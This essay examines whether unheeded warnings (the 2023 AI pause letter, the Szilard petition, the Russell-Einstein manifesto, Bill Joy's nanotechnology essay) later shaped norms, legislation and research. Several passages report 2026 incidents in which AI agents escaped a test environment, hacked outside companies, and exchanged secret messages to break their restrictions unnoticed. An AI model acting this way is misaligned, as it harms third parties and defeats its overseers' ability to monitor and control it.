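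The statement's wording made it easier to sign. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they "don't want a pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement was "softpedaling" and that its mild phrases hid how bad many signatories thought things could get. If he is right, some of them were still concealing what they believed when they signed. A vague statement attracts more signatures, but readers learn less from it about what the signatories think.

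By 2026, senior people at the laboratories were openly discussing a slowdown that outsiders had demanded in 2023. This is the best evidence that the range of acceptable opinion had widened, but it is poor evidence that the pause letter had widened it, because alarming events had come shortly before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it said that its AI was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. On 21 July, a week before the employees' statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt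 "viscerally".

The pause letter might still have helped. In a threshold model, many people can suddenly speak out after years of silence, so the earlier letters could have made it easier to speak and the breach could then have prompted people to do so. But the model would also fit a surge in 2024 or no surge at all, so the timing can't confirm this explanation. Testimony from signatories would be better evidence, and one remark counts against it. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called this the first such letter he found "meaningfully reasonable", which suggests that he had disagreed with the earlier ones rather than been afraid to sign them.

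### What people tell pollsters, and what they do

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63 per cent said so and only 2 per cent said it was advancing too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 per cent said it was moving too fast (reported in Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

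These answers don't commit anyone to a policy, and support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. But voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards to a ban when they could choose. Most questions in that poll paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which is closer to a real campaign, where opponents would say that a ban hands the lead to China.

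Tegmark overstated his own institute's poll when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent had chosen development "as quickly as possible", but some of the others may have been undecided rather than opposed to a race. Campaigners trying to correct people's beliefs about what others think have a particular reason not to exaggerate, because people who discover the exaggeration may distrust the true figures too.

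The same poll found that about half of adults expected advanced AI to arrive "quickly with minimal safeguards". The Future of Life Institute's full report (2025) adds that a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. People who want a halt but think nothing will stop the technology have little reason to campaign or vote for one. A warning that makes their worry common knowledge might encourage them, but if the companies publicly ignore it, it might confirm their belief that protest is useless. To find out which happens, pollsters would need to ask people how many others they think agree with them, and whether they think that agreement matters.

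Voting also depends on how much AI matters to people compared with prices, health care or party loyalty. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may never choose a candidate for that reason. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found bipartisan concern about AI, and the centre concluded that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". This gives politicians an opportunity, but it also suggests that the concern had not yet decided many votes.

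Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. They aren't necessarily being inconsistent, since someone can use today's chatbots and still want companies to delay more powerful ones. But companies earn money from use, whatever their customers tell pollsters, so rising use works against restraint.

People may be more willing to act on a project near their homes. The Annenberg survey found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Residents who fight a data centre over electricity bills can slow AI development a little without having heard of the pause letter, so campaigners shouldn't count them as evidence that the letter worked.

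### A wider window is not yet a norm

When the Overton window widens, people can propose a halt without being dismissed. A norm against dangerous development would also require people to think worse of those who continue it. Bursztyn and colleagues define social norms by the "social sanctions or rewards" that encourage a behaviour. By that definition, a norm of restraint in AI would exist if a laboratory lost staff, customers or standing among its peers because it trained a much stronger model.

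There is little sign of this so far. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but that both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. Altman had attributed OpenAI's pause to the breach, not to anyone's disapproval. A company that pauses out of concern about its own system is being prudent, and may resume once it thinks it has fixed the problem, whether or not anyone objects.

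The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was meant to create a norm against nuclear weapons without the support of the states that have them. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it. All nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined since. Supporters knew the treaty would not directly disarm these states, but they hoped it would stigmatise nuclear weapons, as earlier treaties had stigmatised landmines and cluster bombs, until keeping them became embarrassing.

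Survey experiments offer only limited evidence for this hope. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, writing in the *Journal of Politics* in 2022, found that the treaty's aims were popular with Americans but that support fell when people read their government's arguments against it. If a few official sentences can reduce support, there is not yet much of a stigma. The experiment also measured opinions of the treaty and of disarmament, and someone can favour both without thinking any worse of a president who orders new warheads. A direct test would tell only some people about the treaty, then ask everyone what they think of a leader who keeps the weapons or a bank that finances them.

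The treaty's supporters also have to reach people who care about their disapproval. The participants in Pittsburgh changed their behaviour because of what they believed about their own neighbours. Officials in Washington or Moscow probably care more about their allies, rivals and voters than about countries that never wanted the bomb. An AI researcher probably minds the contempt of colleagues more than that of a duke or a broadcaster, so the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are better placed to start a norm than most of the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. But their statement blames "intense competitive pressure" for the race and does not criticise anyone for giving in to it.

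## Do ignored warnings prepare the ground for later regulation?

Laws often pass years after somebody first proposed them. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book about how issues gain attention in Washington. He described three "streams" that run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should deal with, perhaps because of an accident. In the policy stream, specialists write proposals and revise one another's, mostly unnoticed. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. In DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis's summary of the theory, a policy window is an often fleeting opportunity to join the three streams.

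An official facing a crisis has little time to invent a solution, so she usually adopts one that somebody has already worked out. An ignored warning could have provided that solution, experts to advise her, or a justification she can quote.

Each of these would leave a different trace. If a warning supplied the proposal, the later law should contain wording, definitions or thresholds that appear in the warning but not in other people's earlier drafts. If it supplied the people, its signatories should appear as witnesses, advisers or drafters, and they should have become involved because of the warning. If it supplied the justification, lawmakers should cite it. Citations are the easiest trace to find but the weakest evidence, because politicians also cite warnings to support decisions they have already made.

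### The petition in the secret file

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the War Department. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, and that an unannounced attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Howard Gest, who worked on the project at Oak Ridge and signed Szilard's petition there, quotes this advice in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*.

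Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then appealed to President Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked him not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it, and Gest found another 67 signatures from Oak Ridge in the National Archives.

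Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels. He reluctantly gave it to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols recommended forwarding it to the President, partly because this would make it easier to "control the individual activities of the various scientists". He sent it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who sent it on to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, where it arrived on 1 August. Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

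After the bombings Szilard tried to publish his petition, but Groves had it classified as secret again. One of Groves's officers guessed, in a letter to Szilard, that this was because readers might conclude that dissension in the project had slowed the work. Gest reports that the government did not declassify the petition until September 1958, so voters and lawmakers could not read it for 13 years. The Franck Report came out much sooner, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946, but by then Congress had been arguing about atomic energy for seven months.

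If these warnings did prepare the ground for regulation, they must have done it mainly through the people who wrote and signed them.

### The scientists go to Washington

The policy window opened in October 1945, when the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill. It would have let serving officers run atomic energy and threatened scientists with heavy penalties for security breaches. The House committee planned only one day of hearings but reluctantly added a second after scientists protested. Szilard was among those who testified against the bill.

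Several others from Chicago joined the campaign. John Simpson, who had signed the petition, became the first chairman of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and took leave to advise Senator Brien McMahon, who was preparing a rival bill. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted much of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin*. Katharine Way, another signer, co-edited *One World or None*, a 1946 bestseller about the dangers of atomic war. Groups from the project's sites formed a national federation, whose members lobbied senators and spoke at public meetings. On 1 August 1946, a year after the petition reached Stimson's office, Truman signed McMahon's bill, which put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners.

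These are certainly the same people, but they probably did not need the petition to start campaigning. It never circulated at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, because Oppenheimer dissuaded the physicist Edward Teller from passing it round. Yet scientists there formed an association before the end of August 1945, and about 500 people came to its first meeting. At Oak Ridge, Gest says, scientists had set up an association to discuss political questions in 1944 or early 1945, before the petition existed. Hiroshima gave all of them a reason to speak, and the May-Johnson bill threatened their freedom to work. The Chicago scientists may have been quicker and better prepared because they had already debated the issues, but the comparison with Los Alamos suggests a campaign would have happened without the petition.

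Two government lawyers, James Newman and Byron Miller, did most of the drafting of McMahon's bill, and its text did not come from the warnings either. The Franck Report and the petition had asked the government not to use the bomb without warning, and the report had also urged international control, but neither had addressed who should run the American atomic programme. The United States presented a plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. That plan can't be credited to the Franck Report alone, because two of the government's chief scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had urged Stimson to consider international control as early as September 1944.

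Civilian control did not produce much restraint either. The commissioners oversaw the growth of the American stockpile from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than 18,000 by 1960. A signer who had hoped to prevent an arms race would not have considered the 1946 law a delayed success, though defenders of the scientists can say that military control might have been worse.

### From a manifesto to a test ban

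The philosopher Bertrand Russell tried again in July 1955, when he published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed a few days before his death. Its 11 signatories, most of them scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They can hardly have expected governments to renounce war soon. But they also asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and assess the danger, which did not depend on any government.

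The industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for the meeting. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries gathered in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born, and the meetings continued under that name. Szilard and Rabinowitch attended, 12 years after the Franck Report. Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the manifesto, ran the organisation for its first 16 years. There is little doubt in this case that the warning led to the institution, because the manifesto's signatories called for such a conference and then organised one.

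The next link is much less certain. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but could not agree on how to detect cheating. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", that would record tremors without foreign inspectors being stationed in the country. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the negotiations for a full ban failed.

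The treaty the governments signed left out underground tests, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. Pugwash's clearest contribution was therefore to an agreement that was never reached. Pugwash may still have helped by letting Soviet scientists hear Western arguments about arms control and take them home to officials. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied such contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), thinks they influenced Soviet policy. Among historians, Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to mass protest against nuclear weapons, while Marc Trachtenberg sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement between the superpowers, in which keeping West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons mattered a great deal.

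These accounts are compatible, but they give the manifesto at most a modest share of the credit. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing the following month, 15 months before Russell's press conference. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement. Kingdon's theory predicts roughly this pattern, in which accidents and crises open the window. But it also predicts that governments will use proposals already in circulation, and in this case they set aside the one Pugwash had supplied.

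### Brussels and Bletchley Park

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter appeared while the European Parliament was working on the EU's AI Act. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the Parliament published their own open letter, including Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who were leading its work on the Act. They said they disagreed with the pause letter's more alarmist statements but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules designed for very powerful AI and asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Joe Biden to convene a global summit.

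This shows the people drafting the law explicitly citing the letter less than four weeks after it came out, which is much better evidence than the order of events. But it better supports the claim that the letter added urgency than the claim that it shaped the law's content. Benifei and Tudorache had circulated proposals for regulating general-purpose AI in mid-March, a week or so before the letter, and national governments had included such systems in their own version of the bill in December 2022. The institute had also been lobbying for this since well before the letter. If its arguments influenced the Act, that may have been due more to its lobbyists in Brussels than to the call for a pause.

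The finished Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, including testing and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act does not include a halt. The pause letter had also asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and the Act's threshold is related to that request, but it applies to the computing used to train a single model rather than to data centres.

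Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the summit, rather than Biden or von der Leyen. He announced it on 7 June 2023, and 28 countries and the EU sent representatives to Bletchley Park that November. Axios reported beforehand that Anthony Aguirre, the letter's organiser, was "pretty hopeful" about the summit and thought the British process now offered the best chance of slowing AI down. His hopes for the summit don't explain why Sunak called it.

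The heads of AI companies probably influenced Sunak's decision to hold the summit more than the pause letter did. He met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and six days later all three signed the statement on extinction. Sunak wanted Britain to be a centre of the AI industry, so he could take up a concern that the industry's leaders had endorsed much more easily than a demand that they stop. No official account seems to name the pause letter as a reason for the summit.

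The summit produced a declaration about the risks, promises to cooperate on testing and a permanent British institute to examine new models, but no laboratory agreed to slow down. Aguirre had told Axios that he also hoped for American legislation in 2024, but Congress passed none.

US officials had been writing about AI's benefits and ethical risks for years before the pause letter. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from the federal government, dated between 2016 and 2020. A later rule that resembles something in the letter may therefore have come from that earlier government work.

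### A vetoed bill in California

SB 1047 is the clearest case of a failure that left usable text. The bill, introduced in February 2024 by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes such as mass casualties. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than the riskiness of their uses, and could give the public a false sense of security. He then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill.

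Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which drew on the experts' report. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
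| Plans for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | Dropped |

The same senator carried both bills, some of the same organisations sponsored them, and whole provisions moved from the first to the second, as one would expect if the first had prepared the ground for the second. The veto also affected the second bill, which left out the provisions that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

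SB 1047, though, was not a warning expected to fail. Wiener wanted it to become law, and it lacked only the governor's signature. It also didn't ask anyone to pause. It left text behind because it was drafted as a statute, with definitions and deadlines that lawyers had argued over for months. An open letter contains almost nothing of that kind. The pause letter and the bill did share some supporters, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two well-known AI researchers, signed the letter and later endorsed SB 1047. But both men had been warning about AI for years and might have supported the bill without the letter.

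In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law that would build on the transparency duties already in force in California and New York. It would add regular reports on risk and require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator, which resembles the SB 1047 audit that California had dropped. Audits are common in regulation, so Anthropic may not have taken that idea from SB 1047, but it clearly drew on the existing state laws, because the proposal names them.

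Starting early on AI regulation probably hurt SB 1047's chances in 2024, but it made Wiener's second attempt easier. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* points out that the policy window opened in 2022, before AI had shown most of the large-scale dangers that worried people. Advocates therefore tried to regulate systems that did not yet exist, and opponents could easily call the danger speculative. But a legislature that waits for the danger to appear has to draft its first bill in a hurry.

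### The senator who quoted the pause letter

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres. The draft text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with 16 findings, most of them quotations from industry leaders. One finding names the pause letter and quotes several sentences from it, ending with its demand that "governments should step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not pause. Another quotes the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Sanders cited the pause letter again in the press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

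Three years after the laboratories ignored the letter, it appeared in a bill before Congress. This is the best-documented link between the letter and American legislation. The bill dates from March, and OpenAI's agents did not break out of their test environment until July, so that incident cannot have inspired it.

Still, the borrowed words appear only in the findings, which explain why Congress should act but impose no obligations. The operative clauses would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to have AI products reviewed before release, share the gains with workers and let communities reject a project. The pause letter proposed stopping training runs, not construction. The moratorium was probably modelled on local ones, since Sanders's office noted that more than 100 communities had already enacted moratoriums on data centres and that 12 states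 were considering them. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to report on each data centre's water, noise and wages, which are unrelated to the letter.

The findings would also have been almost as persuasive without the letter. In the same list, Sanders quoted Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei saying in 2026 that they would support a slowdown if others joined in.

By September Sanders had gone further and announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that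 could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

This time Sanders justified the bill differently. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to make them keep those promises. It does not mention the pause letter or the Statement on Superintelligence.

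Sanders seems to have relied less on old warnings once he had incidents to point to. But the incidents do not fully explain the bill either, because he had wanted a pause since March, before the worst of them. His March bill had quoted a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", so the 2025 statement is a plausible source for the idea of a ban, though not for the wording, since Sanders left out the statement's conditions for lifting it. He could also have got the idea elsewhere, for instance from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for stopping.

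Sanders's bill is itself a call for restraint that outsiders expected to fail. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced "long odds" in a Congress that could not agree on much milder rules, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, who credited the two sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

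Unlike an open letter, the bill has parts that a later Congress could reuse. According to Roll Call, it would require companies to submit plans to the new department before developing an advanced system and to get approval before releasing it. It also lists "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. A future drafter who did not want a ban could turn that list into a set of tests.

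### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei, who did not sign the pause letter, called for slower development himself in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He links to the letter as an early proposal for a pause but says that slowing down "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have learned little by studying them during a pause. He compares this to running experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology.

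He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

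This is evidence for the rival explanation from the person best placed to give it. It isn't conclusive, because Amodei runs one of the companies the letter asked to stop and would find it awkward to say the letter was right. The letter also offered an answer to his question about what to do with the time. It called on laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which did not require dangerous models to study. But both of his reasons refer to events in 2026 that would have been just as alarming if nobody had ever proposed a pause.

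Amodei's essay did draw on a more recent statement, the one AI company employees made in July. He borrowed their phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to their website. *Pacing the Frontier* had requested tools, and his plan described what some of them might be: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with China. He had signed the statement himself, so it may have reflected his existing view more than it shaped it. But it probably made his proposal safer for him to publish, because senior people at rival companies had signed too.

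Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further towards legislation by listing five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. For the first he points to SB 53, so some of the text that began in a vetoed bill has now reached a proposal for federal law. His list includes the audits that supporters of the pause letter asked for in 2023, but not a pause, which he still calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

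### A one-page accord and a new Congress

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Amodei called the pact "a start", and Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

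Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. There is no sign that anyone in the White House was thinking of an earlier call for restraint, and a week before the signing Trump had repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The part about outside evaluators resembles the first step of Amodei's plan from earlier that month, and he says that the accord "advocated similar steps", but not that it copied him. If it did, an insider's proposal from a few weeks before shaped the text more than all the earlier open letters.

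Incidents and warnings play different roles in Kingdon's theory, because a shock can open a policy window without determining which policy is adopted. The accord shows how much that choice depends on who is in office. A president who disliked regulation chose self-policing in response to the same failures that had led Sanders to propose prison sentences. But the one-page accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so he left himself some room to change course.

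The politics stream has since changed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could push through a bill that Republicans would not have taken up, though the White House may be hostile. Trump can veto what they pass, and they would need many Republican votes to override him. Democrats drafting a bill can work from Amodei's five principles, the state laws and Sanders's ban, while the pause letter has only two or three sentences they could quote.

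## Do ignored warnings start research fields?

A warning of two or three sentences gives lawmakers little to act on, but it may be enough for a scientist looking for a problem to work on. If it persuades scientists to study a danger, it could do good even if nobody else changes what they do. The best-known case outside AI is an essay about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

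*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, warned about robots and genetic engineering as well as nanotechnology. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He thought all three technologies differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. Building a bomb takes rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas a small group might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. The new technologies could also copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once.

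Joy's nanotechnology example came from Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced the word "nanotechnology" to the public. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. If tough ones escaped, they might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a disaster that enthusiasts called "gray goo". As a defence, Drexler had proposed an immune system for the planet, made of other tiny machines. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

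Joy did not say he expected a refusal. He found "a strong and solid basis for hope" in the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and in the treaties that followed. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder for commercial technologies, and expected strong resistance to the inspections it would need. His "immediate hope" was for a much larger discussion, and he had already suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject through its work with the Pugwash conferences. Joy stated this modest aim in the essay itself, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than Tegmark's remarks, made six months after the pause letter, are of what Tegmark wanted.

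Nobody relinquished anything. The US government had just announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate research across federal agencies. The initiative's budget rose from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004.

### Brown and Duguid look for the brakes

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, answered Joy the same month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision for following the technology and leaving out the people around it. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had expected a miniature nuclear plant in every home, they wrote, but regulators, protesters, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Companies selling genetically modified crops had recently met similar resistance. Brown and Duguid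 added that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial, and that nobody had yet laid out a detailed route from computer simulations of nanomachines to working ones.

Brown and Duguid were still grateful for the warning. Thomas Malthus had predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid called these forecasts "self-unfulfilling prophecies". They thought both men had helped to prevent the futures they described, because people who hear a warning can act on it.

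That is close to what defenders of unheeded warnings claim, but Malthus is a poor example. A longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), attributes the failure of his forecast to more productive farming and to industrial towns where people wanted smaller families. Malthus's warning did not cause farmers to raise their yields. The nuclear example supports Brown and Duguid's argument better, though it also supports Joy's. Protesters and regulators slowed nuclear power because some of them believed it was dangerous and said so.

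The second essay gave a more technical reason for calm. It argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, and that the first artificial replicators would be feeble and work only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could contain them by controlling those conditions. This argument has held up well, since Joy's 20 years passed without an assembler. Brown and Duguid also thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or learning abilities of a five-year-old, and that view has not held up well.

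### Where the attention and the money came from

Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted 183 mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They suspect that Joy's essay did about as much to start this rise as the launch of the federal initiative. Joy's position in the computer industry made him hard to dismiss as a crank, and journalists liked the contrast between his despair and the promoters' excitement. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* both covered the essay.

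The figures can't separate the effect of the essay from that of the initiative, because both date from the first months of 2000. Universities competing for the new money were probably also promoting their own laboratories to reporters, and much of the coverage was about the latest breakthrough. Only about 240 of the extra 1,570 or so annual mentions had appeared by the end of 2000. The rest came after more federal money and Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a 2002 bestseller about a nanotechnology catastrophe. The share of articles that mentioned Joy or self-replication would help, but Bennett and Sarewitz give only totals.

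Money for studying nanotechnology's effects on society was much scarcer than publicity. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, spent about $10 million on such studies in the initiative's first four years, less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly $2.7 billion the federal government spent on nanotechnology over that period. The law required the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, to spend 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. The same share of the nanotechnology budget would have been about $135 million.

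The initiative's planners had promised research on societal implications from the beginning, so even this small commitment did not originate with Joy's essay. Bennett and Sarewitz trace the promise to earlier federal programmes. The genome project had been paying for such work for a decade, and the government's climate research programme had a similar branch. In 1999 a presidential advisory committee on information technology, which Joy co-chaired, had also recommended research on socioeconomic impacts. His work on that committee may therefore have done more for the field than his essay urging scientists to stop.

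Academics had not been demanding the money either. Bennett and Sarewitz found little sign in citation indexes that social scientists or humanists were interested in nanotechnology during the 1990s. Drexler and some activists were already discussing its consequences, as were science fiction writers in at least 37 novels. Scholars took up the subject from about 2001, once they could apply for grants. Bennett and Sarewitz conclude that a federal funding commitment created the field.

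Both men worked at Arizona State University, and when they circulated this draft in January 2005, the NSF was choosing where to put a new centre for this kind of research. That gave them a reason to describe the existing work as thin and badly organised. But they had no obvious reason to play down Joy's influence, and their account is unflattering to their own profession.

### How the feared machines became impossible

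Nanotechnology's promoters did not ignore Joy. Sarewitz and Woodhouse write in *Small Is Powerful* that researchers "quickly mobilized like antibodies to neutralize him". Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said that self-replicating nanobots were "not real now and will never be in the future". John Armstrong, a retired head of research at IBM, recommended that worriers rent Woody Allen's comedy *Sleeper*.

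Bennett and Sarewitz doubt that technical disagreement alone can explain so much hostility. They think the promoters were responding to what Joy's argument implied. If tiny machines could replicate out of control, there would be a strong case for giving up the research that led to them. In their view, most scientists could not contemplate giving up a promising line of research, so "self-replication must be deemed impossible." Bennett and Sarewitz report that the critics kept the scenario out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's social implications.

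If they are right, a warning can bring money to a field and also cause the field to drop the question the warning raised. A funder who wants the technology to succeed can safely pay people to study privacy, jobs or public attitudes. Paying them to ask whether the work should continue is riskier. The introduction to the volume from the NSF's first workshop on the subject, held in September 2000, justified societal research as a way to "boost the NNI's success" (the National Nanotechnology Initiative).

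The explanation is speculative, and it assumes the promoters had fewer options than they did. They could have accepted that replicators were possible and argued for containing them, as Brown and Duguid did. Some opponents of relinquishment argued that nobody could stop the research anyway, which did not require them to say anything about replicators.

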